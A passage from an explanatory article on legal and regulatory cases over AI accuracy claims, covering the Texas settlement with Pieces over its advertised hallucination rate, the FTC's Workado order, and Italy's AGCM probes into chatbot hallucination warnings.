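Apple replied that it had announced a gradual release, that it had delivered many of the features, and that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri. It also argued that any damages disappear once the promised feature arrives. No court ruled on that argument because the parties settled. Delivering a feature late might reduce what a company owes, but it doesn't change whether "Available Now" was true when a customer read it.

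### Advertised accuracy rates

Two other American cases concern claims about accuracy itself. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, after an investigation found that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The announcement does not include a corrected rate.

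Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. No court ruled on the dispute. By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. A hospital would also need to know what counts as severe, and whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or single facts.

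According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces to either clearly disclose what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces must also tell customers about known risks and limitations. The agreement ends after five years.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that Workado or the underlying model's developer had trained the model to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right only about 53% of the time. The FTC's press release describes the 53% as accuracy on general-purpose content, which sounds as if it included human writing. The formal analysis gives the figure only for AI-generated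 text, so the figure doesn't show how often the tool mislabeled human writing as AI-generated.

In August 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to approve a final order that bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence.

The Workado case is relevant to AI search because Workado's claim went beyond the material the model was built for. OpenAI could have faced a similar objection if it had advertised GPT-5 thinking's low error rate on public test prompts as the rate for users' own questions, but it published both rates.

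The FTC has continued to bring such cases. In January 2026 it settled with Growth Cave, which had promised that its software would automate nearly all the work of running an online course, though users had to do most of it by hand. In March it settled with Air AI, which claimed that its product could replace customer-service staff. But in December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, because the original complaint did not meet its standards. None of the FTC cases that Loeb & Loeb lists is about how often a general chatbot or search engine gives false answers.

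### Whether a warning is enough

Google's AI Overviews carry the warning "AI responses may include mistakes." Companies can make a good case for such warnings, which are true, appear where people use the product, and contradict any impression that the answers are always right. Microsoft warned its audience about mistakes at the Bing launch. Choosing an error rate to print instead would also be hard, because the rate depends so much on the test. The FTC's policy statement supports the companies on one point, since it notes that an omission isn't always deceptive, even if consumers would benefit from the missing information.

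Critics can answer that a general warning doesn't include an error rate. "May include mistakes" is true of a product that gets one answer in a thousand wrong and of one that gets four in ten wrong, so it can't help anyone choose between them or decide how much to check. A company that can't give one rate for all questions could still give separate rates for, say, health questions and recent news.

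A warning in the product also does little to correct a misleading advertisement. According to the FTC's policy statement, routine disclaimers may not correct a deceptive message, and a company may break the law by attracting a customer through deception even if the customer later learns the truth. A warning about mistakes under an AI Overview therefore wouldn't necessarily excuse a misleading video that had persuaded people to try the product. If the video was misleading because it showed a staged conversation, adding the same warning to the video wouldn't help either, because viewers still wouldn't know the conversation was staged.

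Italy's consumer regulator, the AGCM, investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of Nova AI for allegedly failing to warn users clearly, immediately and intelligibly that their chatbots' answers could be false, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. DeepSeek had displayed only a generic notice, not translated into Italian, that its replies were "for reference only", according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The Mistral case was based on articles 20 to 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, which implement the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices.

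The AGCM closed all three cases in April 2026 after the companies made binding commitments to explain the risk better. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* says the improvements cover websites and apps, including the stages before users buy or register. The regulator found no infringement and imposed no fines, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). The cases concerned whether users see and understand the warning, not how often the chatbots are wrong, and they show that a vague notice in a foreign language can attract a regulator's attention.

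Together with the American cases, this gives companies an awkward incentive not to publish error rates. Pieces and Workado got into trouble over specific numbers that regulators could challenge, while a company that publishes no rate and displays a clear general warning gives regulators less to test. The Texas settlement allows a better approach, since Pieces can still advertise its hallucination rate if it explains what the number means or has an auditor substantiate it.
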